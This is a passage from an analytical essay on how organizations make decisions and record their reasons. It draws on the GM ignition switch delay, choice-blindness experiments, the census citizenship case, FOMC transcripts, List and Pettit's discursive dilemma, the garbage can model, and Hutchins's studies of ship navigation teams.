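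Some employees did see the danger. In October 2005, a GM employee's Chevrolet Impala shut off when she hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour. She wrote to colleagues that this was a serious safety problem and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before a member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce read her e-mail aloud. Another employee, Steven Oakley, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he thought GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. Reclassifying the stalls as a safety problem would have meant telling several committees that they were wrong, and someone in Oakley's position had little reason to do that. Valukas testified that GM's staff kept treating the problem as a matter of convenience until about 2009.

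### One part number for two switches

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, discussed a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi in late 2005. In April 2006 he approved a new version, which went into production that summer or later. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) puts the added cost at 90 cents a part, plus about $400,000 for tooling. But according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014), Valukas's report describes the change as free because Delphi had created the design five years earlier.

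GM's rules required a new part number for a change like this. The same switch had received one earlier, when engineers modified it to stop cars failing to start in the cold. This time DeGiorgio kept the old number. Jennings and Trautman write that Delphi's staff objected in e-mails but went ahead. DeGiorgio told Valukas's team that he remembered none of this, and he offered no explanation.

Anyone at GM who looked up the part would now conclude that every Cobalt had the same switch. Investigators could see that the accident figures for cars before and after the 2008 model year were very different, but a switch that had stayed the same could hardly be the reason. Only someone who knew the switch had changed could recognize the figures as good evidence against the old one. Valukas thought it highly likely that GM would have finished its investigation much sooner if others had known about the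 change.

An investigator who finds no record at least knows that something is missing. Here the record existed, looked complete and was wrong.

### Outsiders make the connection

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University worked out that an ignition switch in the Accessory position would disable the airbags. GM's engineers did not accept this until January 2014. The trooper's report had been in the company's files for much of that time, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

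GM's staff noticed by 2007 that airbags in Cobalts were failing to deploy. In 2009 they connected the failures to the car's "power mode", meaning whether its electronics were in Run, Accessory or Off. The ignition switch is one of the parts that set the power mode, yet GM took four more years to trace the failures to it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concludes that NHTSA missed the defect too.

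By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that a jury might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem alone for so long. GM assigned an investigator that August. Over the next two years it commissioned several engineering studies and an outside consultant's analysis. Meanwhile, DeGiorgio told the safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart two switches and found that they differed. GM had not done this in more than seven years of investigations. Delphi confirmed in October that the switch had been changed. By Valukas's count, GM took ten months after the expert's discovery to recall the car.

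The recall began with almost 800,000 cars and grew to 2.59 million, Insurance Journal reported. In June 2014 GM still put the death toll at 13, but by the summer of 2015 the count had passed 100, according to Jennings and Trautman. GM hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to set up a compensation program for the injured and the families of the dead, as an alternative to lawsuits. It also paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect late and later forfeited $900 million to settle criminal charges.

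### Nods and salutes

Valukas had about 70 days for his inquiry, and his team held about 350 interviews, some lasting six to eight hours. He still could not identify an actual decision-maker among "an astonishing number of committees", as NAFUSA quotes him.

He did learn what tended to happen in such meetings. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone in the room nods at a proposed plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outward to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else.

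Minutes of a meeting that ended in nods would record an agreed plan, which a reader would take for a decision, so GM's files may make the company look more decisive than it was. But the descriptions of both gestures concern a general habit and do not establish what happened at any particular meeting about the Cobalt. Valukas wrote that in most cases he could not identify a management action or directive as the reason for what an employee did, but he did not rule out that years of severe cost-cutting had played a part.

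### How much of this was one man's doing?

Much of what happened can be traced to DeGiorgio. He approved a switch that he knew was below specification and later changed it without changing the part number. He denied the change to company investigators in 2009 and 2012 and in a 2013 deposition, according to *DeGiorgio* (Auberno, 2014). Valukas's team interviewed hundreds of witnesses and found no one else who knew that the switch was out of specification, and Fortune (2014) called it "his secret".

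As an explanation of the defect, this is fairly complete. When Delphi reported the low torque in 2002, it warned that a fix might crack the rotors, wear out the mechanism early and interfere with the electrical functions. DeGiorgio replied that he did not want to compromise the electrical performance, or the part's approval for production, under any circumstances. He was struggling with what he called "the switch from hell", and he protected the feature he was most worried about. It was a bad choice, but not a mysterious one. (DeGette's complaint that the approval had not been fully explained makes more sense as a question about the company, which let one engineer approve such a part without anyone checking.)

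DeGiorgio explains the delay less well. In early 2005 GM told dealers that low torque was causing the stalls, so the committees already knew what was wrong with the switch. They did not know that it also fell short of GM's specification, because DeGiorgio had left a direct question about this unanswered. Knowing this might have embarrassed them into acting, but they most needed to know about the airbags. His silence probably did the most damage between 2007 and 2013, when it misled the investigators, though even then GM had the trooper's finding. GM was already slow to act before DeGiorgio concealed anything, and it took another ten months to issue the recall after the expert discovered the change he had hidden.

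DeGiorgio may not have been the only one who knew about the change. According to a footnote in the report, cited by Insurance Journal, a handful of other engineers received copies of e-mails about the changed part. Jennings and Trautman, citing the New York Times, write that DeGiorgio asked a safety committee to change the switch in 2005 and that it refused. If so, he may have changed the part quietly in 2006 to get around the committees, though this is a guess about something he says he cannot remember. He maintains that he did his job and did nothing wrong.

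Although one man and his e-mails can explain the defect, apparently no one person can explain the delay. Valukas could reconstruct most of it by combining what the engineers, the lawyers, Delphi and the outsiders had each known. The largest remaining gap is why GM had not considered stalling a safety issue, which DeGette told the hearing the report did not fully explain. The explanation of the committees' later conduct depends on that view of stalling, so it is incomplete too.

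### Too few people, or the wrong ones

GM dismissed 15 people after the report, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product-liability lawyer, and disciplined five others. Representative Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing, asked how a company could change its culture while keeping nearly all of its 210,000 employees. The report had cleared Barra and the general counsel, and DeGette objected that it blamed no one in high leadership. Laura Christian, whose daughter Amber Marie Rose died in a Cobalt in 2005, still questioned whether GM's leaders had been unaware of the problem, MPR News reported.

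GM had commissioned the inquiry, and *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (New Economic Perspectives, 2014) argued that the law firms it chose had obvious conflicts of interest and should have refused the work. Valukas said that GM gave him unfettered access, but according to WBOI (2014) he had only limited access to Delphi's records and none to its employees. This seriously limited the inquiry, because Delphi had known about both the low torque and the unchanged part number. His report also does not mention e-mails that a GM contractor exchanged with Delphi in December 2013, weeks before the date when Barra and other executives said they learned how serious the problem was.

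ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, disputed some of the criticism of GM's legal department. Jennings and Trautman think that investigators in such cases look for deliberate misconduct, and that everyone relaxes when they find none. In their view, pressure over costs leads engineers to underestimate risks unintentionally. This is plausible, but it is somewhat at odds with their description of the affair as "an elaborate cover-up".

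The most damaging criticism concerns the convenience label. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had fought and lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The group also complained that Valukas had interviewed nobody about the choice in 2001 of a short plunger over the longer one that GM adopted five years later. The engineers may not have known about the airbags, but GM as a company knew that others considered stalling dangerous, because it had argued the point with its regulator in 2004. GM therefore also had an interest in defending the convenience label.

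Valukas testified that he had found nobody who deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered to be safety information. That finding offers limited reassurance, because an employee who had learned to think of stalls as an inconvenience could have kept quiet about them without withholding anything they considered safety information.

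## Do official reasons record how a decision was made?

General Motors left its ignition switch unchanged in 2005 because, it said, no repair offered an acceptable business case. A reason like this, which an organization records or gives to outsiders, is called an official rationale. Investigators rely on official rationales because they are often the earliest explanation available. But several sociologists and organization theorists have argued that people often come up with them after the decision, thinking of those who may later judge it.

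### Writing for someone who may complain

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose its patients, but the clinic's case folders often lacked the facts he needed. In a 1967 essay on the "good" reasons for "bad" clinic records, he argued that the staff were behaving sensibly. They gained little from describing every case in full for a researcher who might turn up years later. But they did have to worry that somebody would ask whether the clinic had treated a patient properly, so they kept notes that a colleague could use to put together a defensible history if needed. Garfinkel compared the folders to the records of a contract.

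Even if every line in such a folder is true, a reader may not be able to tell why the clinic accepted one applicant and turned away another. The staff wrote for colleagues who already knew how the clinic worked, so the gaps are not a sign of concealment. Ginsberg, a psychologist who cited Garfinkel in a letter to a psychiatric journal, blamed distorted records partly on the data that insurers and accrediting bodies demand. If that is right, stricter documentation rules may lead to longer files from which readers learn less about how decisions were made.

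Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, made a similar argument about whole procedures. An organization gains legitimacy and resources by adopting procedures that society considers rational, even if they don't improve the work. When a procedure would interfere with the work, the organization "decouples" the two, keeping the procedure on paper while people do the job another way. One of their examples is economic analysis that perhaps nobody in a company reads or believes. It still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show they decided prudently.

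NASA's flight reviews are only a partial example of official reasons that don't record how a decision was made, because engineers argued over real calculations in them. A better example is Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem while it was still unsolved. Thiokol's engineer made the request because someone had asked him to.

In a 1981 paper, Martha Feldman and James March observed that organizations gather far more information than they use, complain of having too little while ignoring what they have, and collect much of the information justifying a decision after they have more or less made it. Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses the paper, explains that the volume of information serves as a measure of the decision-maker's competence. Feldman and March also had less cynical explanations. For instance, managers ask for too much information because they get blamed more often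 for overlooking a fact than for requesting a useless one. Either way, a large amount of information on file doesn't show that the decision depended on it.

The psychologist Karl Weick thought that people commonly act first and work out afterwards what they were doing, and that they need not be lying or protecting themselves when they do this. He drew on another of Garfinkel's studies, in which jurors seemed to settle on an outcome and only then decide what made it correct. This argument is harder to test than the others. A juror who sincerely remembers weighing the evidence first may be right, or may have put that memory together later, and an interview would not show which.

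### Choice blindness

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by ensuring that the reason people give cannot be the true one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

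Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was at most 26 per cent when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose, and unlimited time helped a little. They were no better at catching the switch when the two faces looked very different. According to the British Psychological Society, interviews after the experiment suggested that participants had missed the switch and were not just too embarrassed to mention it.

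The participants then explained choices they had not made. Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a switch, found these explanations just as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations were demonstrably false, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the switched photograph. Others reflected the real choice, such as a remark about the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph on the table was not smiling. Many were too general to assign to either face.

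Hall (2010) repeated the trick with tastes and smells. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, and that fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is true. They do not show how often everyday explanations are false. When there was no switch, the reasons may well have been correct. Johansson and colleagues mention the "radical" possibility that made-up reasons are the norm, but their design could not establish it. A choice between two faces that takes a few seconds and has no consequences may also be unusually easy to forget.

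### From one person to an organization

Witnesses and minute-takers are individuals, so their accounts can be wrong even when they are sincere. Jerald Mason of Thiokol, for example, may have been sincere but mistaken when he played down how much NASA had influenced him the night before the Challenger launch.

The 13 per cent figure cannot be applied directly to organizations, because they differ from the participants in ways that make a false explanation less likely in some respects and more likely in others. Organizations have dated drafts, e-mails and colleagues who remember things differently. A participant who had kept a copy of the chosen photograph would have caught the trick immediately. But every participant had chosen a face, whereas the person who explains an organization's decision may have had no part in it. Daft and Weick point out that people do all the interpreting in an organization,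 yet the organization preserves knowledge and habits as they come and go. A new manager may therefore explain an old decision in good faith from the file alone, repeating whatever its writer chose to include. An organization can also spend weeks preparing its explanation with legal advice, which gives it an opportunity to lie deliberately, something no participant had reason to do.

An official rationale can also guide decisions made after it is written down. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* treats a patient's file as helping to produce the patient's history as well as representing it. Similarly, General Motors' convenience label was a cause of what engineers did next, even if they had first chosen it for some other reason.

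### The Chenery rule

American courts use the Chenery rule to review federal agencies' decisions without having to work out what officials were thinking. They uphold or overturn a decision based only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the government's lawyers cannot defend it with a better reason they thought of for the trial. Midpage's case summary, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), traces the rule to SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943).

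In that case the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The commission relied on earlier court rulings, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order and refused to uphold it on any other ground. The commission then reached the same result with new reasons, openly written after it had made its choice, that cited its own experience with reorganizations. In 1947 the Court let the order stand.

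So the rule makes agencies commit to a reason that a court can examine, but it doesn't guarantee that they acted for that reason. Judges have mostly accepted this. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency might also have had unstated ones. The Court regarded inquiries into officials' motives as a serious intrusion on another branch of government, allowed only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

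### The census question

That case concerned a plan to ask every household in the 2020 census about citizenship. The government's own experts predicted that many immigrants would refuse to take part and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the question in a March 2018 memo. He wrote that the Justice Department had asked for the question because it needed better citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

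States, cities and private groups sued. In June the government gave the trial court its administrative record, the materials that Ross had considered, including the Justice Department's letter. The record showed a request, then an analysis, then a decision. Soon afterwards the government added a second memo, in which Ross disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record must be incomplete, and the court ordered the government to complete it.

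The new documents showed that Ross wanted the question before the Justice Department asked for it. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found that he had taken steps to reinstate it a week into his tenure, with no sign of concern for voting rights. His staff tried to get other agencies to request the data. When that failed, they eventually persuaded the part of the Justice Department that enforces the Voting Rights Act to ask.

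Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Court's opinion. He and the four other conservative justices agreed that the evidence before Ross was good enough to support his decision. But Roberts and the four liberal justices sent the decision back because the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that judicial review would be an "empty ritual" if courts had to accept such reasons, as The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) reported. Under the ordinary Chenery approach, Ross would probably have won, because his memo gave a reason that made sense at the time of the announcement.

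Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual, according to the Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019). Justice Samuel Alito thought that judges should not ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones. This worry has some merit, because officials routinely act for political reasons that they leave out of their memos, so almost any decision could lead to a trial about motives. The case may also be a weaker precedent than it looks. *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) points out that the government had conceded in the lower court that proof of a pretext would justify sending the decision back, so the justices did not have to settle that question.

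The courts never established why Ross wanted the question. Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that enforcing the Voting Rights Act was not the real reason but wrote that he could not determine what was. The government dropped the question in July 2019. A court can therefore find that an official reason is false and still be unable to explain the decision.

### A committee that did not know about its transcripts

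Some organizations record their reasoning as it happens. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, is made up of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks, and 12 of these 19 members vote at any one meeting. Since the 1970s, the staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. The staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the bank to be more open. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

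The older transcripts give outsiders about as direct a view as they can get of a powerful committee making decisions. Members argued about the economy and the interest rate before they voted, which is evidence against the idea that reasons always come later. The transcripts also show how much the public record left out. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used the economist Ellen Meade's coding of what each member said and how each voted. Between 1989 and 1992, voting members spoke against the proposal of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, 48 times, and in 27 of those cases the same member then voted for it.

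Greenspan opposed publishing the transcripts. He told Congress that members would stop raising half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers have since been able to check his prediction by comparing meetings from before and after members learned about the transcripts.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the four years on either side of the change for the 19 members serving when it happened. When they debated policy afterwards, each member used 30 per cent more words on average but spoke 16 per cent fewer times and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members also cited 45 per cent more numbers. This suggests that prepared speeches replaced some of the conversation, though the bank also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

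Meade and Stasavage found that members were also less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposal after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy. Swank and colleagues counted 48 spoken dissents by voting members in 1989–92 and 27 in 1994–97. But dissenting votes fell more steeply, from 35 to 13, although the bank had always published the votes. Publishing the transcripts is unlikely to have made members more afraid of a public vote, so something else may also have been reducing disagreement. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes in their statistical model, which makes their result for speech more convincing than the raw counts.

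Members may also have moved their real arguments outside the meeting. Greenspan had predicted that they would talk one-on-one beforehand and use the meeting to announce their positions. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, later described a gathering of the governors on the day before the meeting as the place for "a serious exchange of ideas". The regional presidents did not attend. Calomiris (2020) also argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and notes that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, compared with more than half in the decades before. But Meyer joined too late to know whether such talks were rarer before 1993. Hansen and colleagues doubt that these talks explain the changes in speech, because their results became stronger when they looked only at the presidents, who had fewer chances to meet the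 chairman privately.

The committee may have decided better while leaving a less candid record of how it decided. Hansen and colleagues found that newer members, who had the most reputation to gain, brought more data to the discussion of the economy and strayed less from the group in the policy debate. Yet their colleagues, Greenspan especially, took up the newer members' topics more often than before. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimate that openness made members' recommendations more accurate overall, though it helped in recessions and hurt in booms. Their estimate depends on a model of what the right policy was in each period, so it is less direct than a count of questions.

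### Reconstruction, formality or pretext

An official rationale that does not describe how a decision was made may be an honest mistake, a routine or a lie, and investigators need different evidence to identify each.

In a sincere reconstruction, the writer believes the explanation but put it together after the decision. Such an explanation often contains something the decision-makers could not have had in mind, like the dark hair in the choice-blindness experiment. An obvious example is a memo that justifies a choice with a test result from the following month. Investigators can look for such anachronisms by comparing the explanation with dated drafts and messages. They should also question people separately, since people who reconstructed the decision on their own will probably differ in the details. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from accurate memory or from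 having read the same file.

A formality is a reason that someone gives because a form or procedure requires one. The people involved don't expect it to describe the decision, and they will usually admit this if asked, as the Thiokol engineer did. The same wording tends to appear in the files of different decisions. An investigator can check whether the organization ever refused a request at that stage. If reviewers approved every request regardless of the reason given, the reasons probably had no influence.

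A stated reason is a pretext only if someone knew it was not the real one and used it to mislead. A reason recorded after the decision is not necessarily a pretext, because honest reconstructions are also written afterward. The census documents were damaging because they showed that people had already settled on the outcome and then tried several agencies until one agreed to supply a reason. Even so, people can want something for one reason and later come to believe in another. Private messages that contradict the public reason are better evidence of pretext, as are attempts to keep the earlier history out of the record.

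It also helps to know whether the decision would have changed without the stated reason. Researchers who doubt the reasons an AI model gives can sometimes test this by running the model again. Investigators can't rerun a government department's decision, so they have to rely on events that happen to provide a test. This happened in the census case, when the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the Justice Department the citizenship data it had asked for, and the department declined.

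## Can a group conclude what none of its members concluded?

A group can make a decision without having a consistent reason for it, even if all its members think clearly and tell the truth. An investigator who wants to compare the official rationale with the real reason may therefore be wrong to assume that there was a real reason.

Suppose three managers have to decide whether to recall a car. They agree that a recall is right if a part is below specification and a shortfall would matter for safety, and wrong otherwise. They vote on each question:

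| | Is the part below specification? | Would a shortfall matter for safety? | Should we recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | yes |
| Baker | yes | no | no |
| Cole | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager's answers are consistent. Baker thinks the shortfall is harmless, and Cole thinks there isn't one. But the majority's answers break the rule that all three accepted. As a group, they hold that the part is below specification, that this matters for safety, and that they should not recall the car, although no single manager believes all of these claims.

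The secretary now has to write down why the company decided against a recall. Baker's and Cole's reasons each lost by two votes to one. Someone who reads the minutes years later may suspect that the managers knowingly left a dangerous car on the road, although the only manager who thought it dangerous voted to recall it.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) argue in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise in any group that reasons together, and they call it the discursive dilemma. There is no recall if the group votes on the conclusion, but there is one if it votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion from them.

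In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the employees vote on the claims and deduce their decision from the results, the group will accept a sacrifice that every member opposes.

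The dilemma need not be rare. Two premises allow four combinations of views. If each of three people is equally likely to hold any of the four, independently of the others, the dilemma arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. The figure approaches 25 per cent in very large groups. Colleagues who share information probably agree more often than this assumes, which would make the dilemma less common.

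### List and Pettit's theorem

A different voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit considered all rules that turn the members' judgments into a group judgment and meet these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and logically consistent ("universal domain").
- It gives every member the same weight ("anonymity").
- It treats every proposition alike, so the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions ("systematicity").

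They also required the group's judgments to be as rational as those of its members. The group must take a position on every question, must not contradict itself, and must accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. They proved that no rule can guarantee all this when a group of two or more people must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

The example of the three managers shows why. Two of them accept that the part is below specification, two accept that a shortfall would matter, and two accept that these claims are not both true. If the rule treats people and propositions equally, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must still take a position on whether both claims are true, and the only position left is that they are. But then it must also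 accept each claim separately, and it has accepted neither.

A group therefore has to give something up, and its choice affects who can later explain the decision. It can give up equal weight by letting one person decide, and that person's reasons are then the group's. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly rely on their directors in this way. The group can also try to bring its members' views closer together. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority's answers will then match those of the person in the middle, so at least one member can explain the group's whole position.

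A group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them, which treats some propositions differently from others. The result is a clear chain of reasons, but possibly one that no member believes, as with the pay rise. A group can also require larger majorities and accept that some questions will stay open. For three questions, requiring a majority of more than two thirds prevents contradictions. The three managers would then have to be unanimous, so they would reach no verdict on any question.

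List and Pettit concede that the theorem's condition of treating all propositions alike is demanding, and it seems strange when everybody agrees that the recall depends on the other two answers. But the theorem shows that the members' opinions alone cannot explain what a group decided. An investigator also needs to know which questions the members voted on and how they combined the answers.

### Is such a group an agent?

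The same difficulty can arise over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. To stay consistent with its earlier votes, it may have to make cuts that most of its members now oppose.

In a later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has beliefs and goals, acts on them and keeps them reasonably consistent. Its beliefs are also somewhat independent of its members' beliefs, because you cannot work them out by asking the members what they think about each question.

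An individualist can reply that only the members did anything. People voted in January and June, and in September people chose to honour those votes. On this view, "the party believes in cuts" is shorthand for what they did. List and Pettit would agree that a group acts only through its members, so the dispute is partly about which description is more useful. The individualist's description is enough to explain a decision if the earlier votes and the rule for combining them are on record. Without those records, the September decision could look inexplicable even if everyone interviewed about it answered honestly.

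### Decisions that leave the problem behind

The members discussed so far knew what they were deciding and had settled views about it. This was not true of the committees at General Motors, where people nodded at plans they did not mean to carry out. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) describe what they call organized anarchies, in which goals are inconsistent, members don't understand the organization's processes, and people drift in and out of decisions. They thought almost every organization is like this some of the time, and universities especially.

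In their model, four things flow through an organization more or less independently. Problems are whatever people are worried about. Solutions are products or ideas that somebody already favours, and they may exist before there is a problem for them to solve. Participants have limited time and other demands on it. Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to make a decision, such as hiring someone or signing a contract. Each choice opportunity is a "garbage can" into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so the outcome depends heavily on timing.

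Cohen and colleagues simulated this on a computer with ten choices, ten decision-makers and twenty problems over twenty time periods. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten periods. In every period, each decision-maker put energy into whichever available choice was closest to completion, and the simulation assigned each problem to a choice by the same rule. The organization made a choice once the total energy put into that choice was enough to deal with all the problems attached to it at that moment. The researchers ran the simulation 324 times, varying the workload, who could take part in which choice, which problems people could raise in which choice, and how energy was distributed.

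On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. They made choices in three ways. In "resolution", the organization worked on the problems attached to a choice until it had solved them. In "oversight", it made the choice quickly while the problems were attached elsewhere. In "flight", the problems moved to another choice, which made the original one easy. Only about 40 per cent of choices resolved any problem. Even when organizations had three times as much energy as the problems required, only 55 per cent did, so lack of energy was not the only cause. In organizations with a hierarchy, important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones.

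A group's flight from its task could badly mislead someone reading the minutes. Suppose a committee meets to choose new software, but its members spend weeks arguing about a staff shortage. Then a budget meeting is announced, the members take their staffing complaint there, and the committee approves the software in five minutes. The minutes show a long discussion of staffing followed by a purchase, so a reader will naturally conclude that the software was meant to make up for the shortage.

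The simulation is weak evidence about how often this happens. Cohen and colleagues based its assumptions largely on seven studies of universities, but the figure of 12.3 unsolved problems is the program's output, not a count from any university. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the program and found that its decision-makers moved in lockstep, whereas the theory describes loose, independent streams. The original paper had already reported that problems and decision-makers tended to follow each other from choice to choice. In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) replied that the critics' attempt to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit. In *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review*, Healy (2010) quotes a defence of the original paper that treats the simulations as illustrations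 of the paper's central image.

That defence makes the criticism less damaging, but it also means the numbers are weak evidence. The idea of flight is still useful because an investigator can check for it by finding out whether anyone was still working on the problem after the decision that supposedly dealt with it.

### How a ship's crew finds its position

A group can also divide up its reasoning and leave a clear record of it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent time on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the navigation team as a single computing system and argues that groups can have cognitive properties that one could not predict from their members.

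One person can usually navigate a ship alone on the open sea. Near a harbour there may be too much to do, and a team takes over. In Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), Charles Bazerman summarizes the procedure, which the team usually repeats every three minutes:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three known landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off the bearing, or direction, of each.
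2. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship lies where the lines meet.

The observers look at the landmarks, and the plotter works out where the ship is without looking at them. Bazerman notes that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment. Still, it is easy to explain how the team arrived at a position, because its intermediate results pass openly between people and instruments. Each bearing is first a reading on a scale, then a spoken number, then a log entry, and finally a pencil line on the chart. If the ship ran aground, an investigator could compare the log with the chart and redraw the lines.

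The method also exposes mistakes in time to correct them. Two lines are enough to give a position, but they would cross somewhere even if one was wrong. A third line normally forms a small triangle with the others, and a bad bearing makes the triangle bigger. A ten-degree error in the bearing of a landmark two kilometres away moves the line by about 350 metres.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them before they left the team. To catch an error, someone must be able to see or hear it, know what to expect, and be paying attention. It also helps if that person thinks about the task differently from the one who made the error. An observer may treat a bearing as three digits to read out, whereas the plotter must treat it as a direction. Sailors start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so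 the people who receive the numbers have usually done the job of the people who send them.

The records don't always show why an error happened. If an observer sights the wrong tower, the log will contain a correct reading of that tower, and perhaps only the observer's memory can explain why. A lapse of attention by the observer is still part of the explanation. The sociologist Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium, therefore goes too far when he takes Hutchins to have shown that thinking consists of passing representations from one medium to another, which leaves nothing for psychology to study.

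An engineering breakdown disabled an important navigational instrument while a ship was entering harbour. After a chaotic period, the crew settled into a new way of working. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, shows that this arrangement came from individuals adjusting to what their own tasks seemed to require, and concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. The crew's way of organizing itself could be harder to explain than its results. A log of bearings would not reveal how the arrangement arose, but Hutchins had detailed observations of the crew at work.

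### Groups simulated as neural networks

Hutchins also wanted to know how communication affects what a group concludes, so he simulated groups in which each member was a small neural network. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain the type of network he used. The links between its nodes represent constraints, and activation spreads along them until the network settles into an interpretation that satisfies the constraints as well as it can. In their own version, each node represents one belief, which makes the network much easier to read than a large trained one, whose information is spread across its parameters.

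Even a single network of this kind can show confirmation bias by giving too little weight to evidence against an interpretation it has settled on. In Hutchins's simulations, isolated networks often reached different interpretations if they differed in their starting point, their evidence or their internal links. When the networks communicated from the beginning, each was pushed toward agreement with the others, and the group usually became more biased than isolated members were. When Hutchins made the networks more persuasive to one another, they moved in clusters to one interpretation or another and then barely responded to new evidence, according to passages from his book reproduced in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020).

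Hutchins concluded that more communication is not always better. He answered only "Perhaps" when asked whether real groups communicate richly enough for this to happen, but he cited a study by Buckhout in which groups of witnesses to a crime jointly described the suspect. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individuals but contained significantly more invented details.

*Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes later simulations by Glinton and colleagues which show that a group's change of mind can be hard to explain. Some members receive unreliable sensor readings about whether a claim is true, and the others rely on what their neighbours tell them. Each member adopts the claim and informs its neighbours only once its estimate of the claim's probability passes a threshold. In one example the threshold is 0.80. After nine readings, one member has reached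 0.85 and has told its neighbours, but several others are at 0.79. A tenth reading then sets off a chain reaction in which the whole network adopts the claim.

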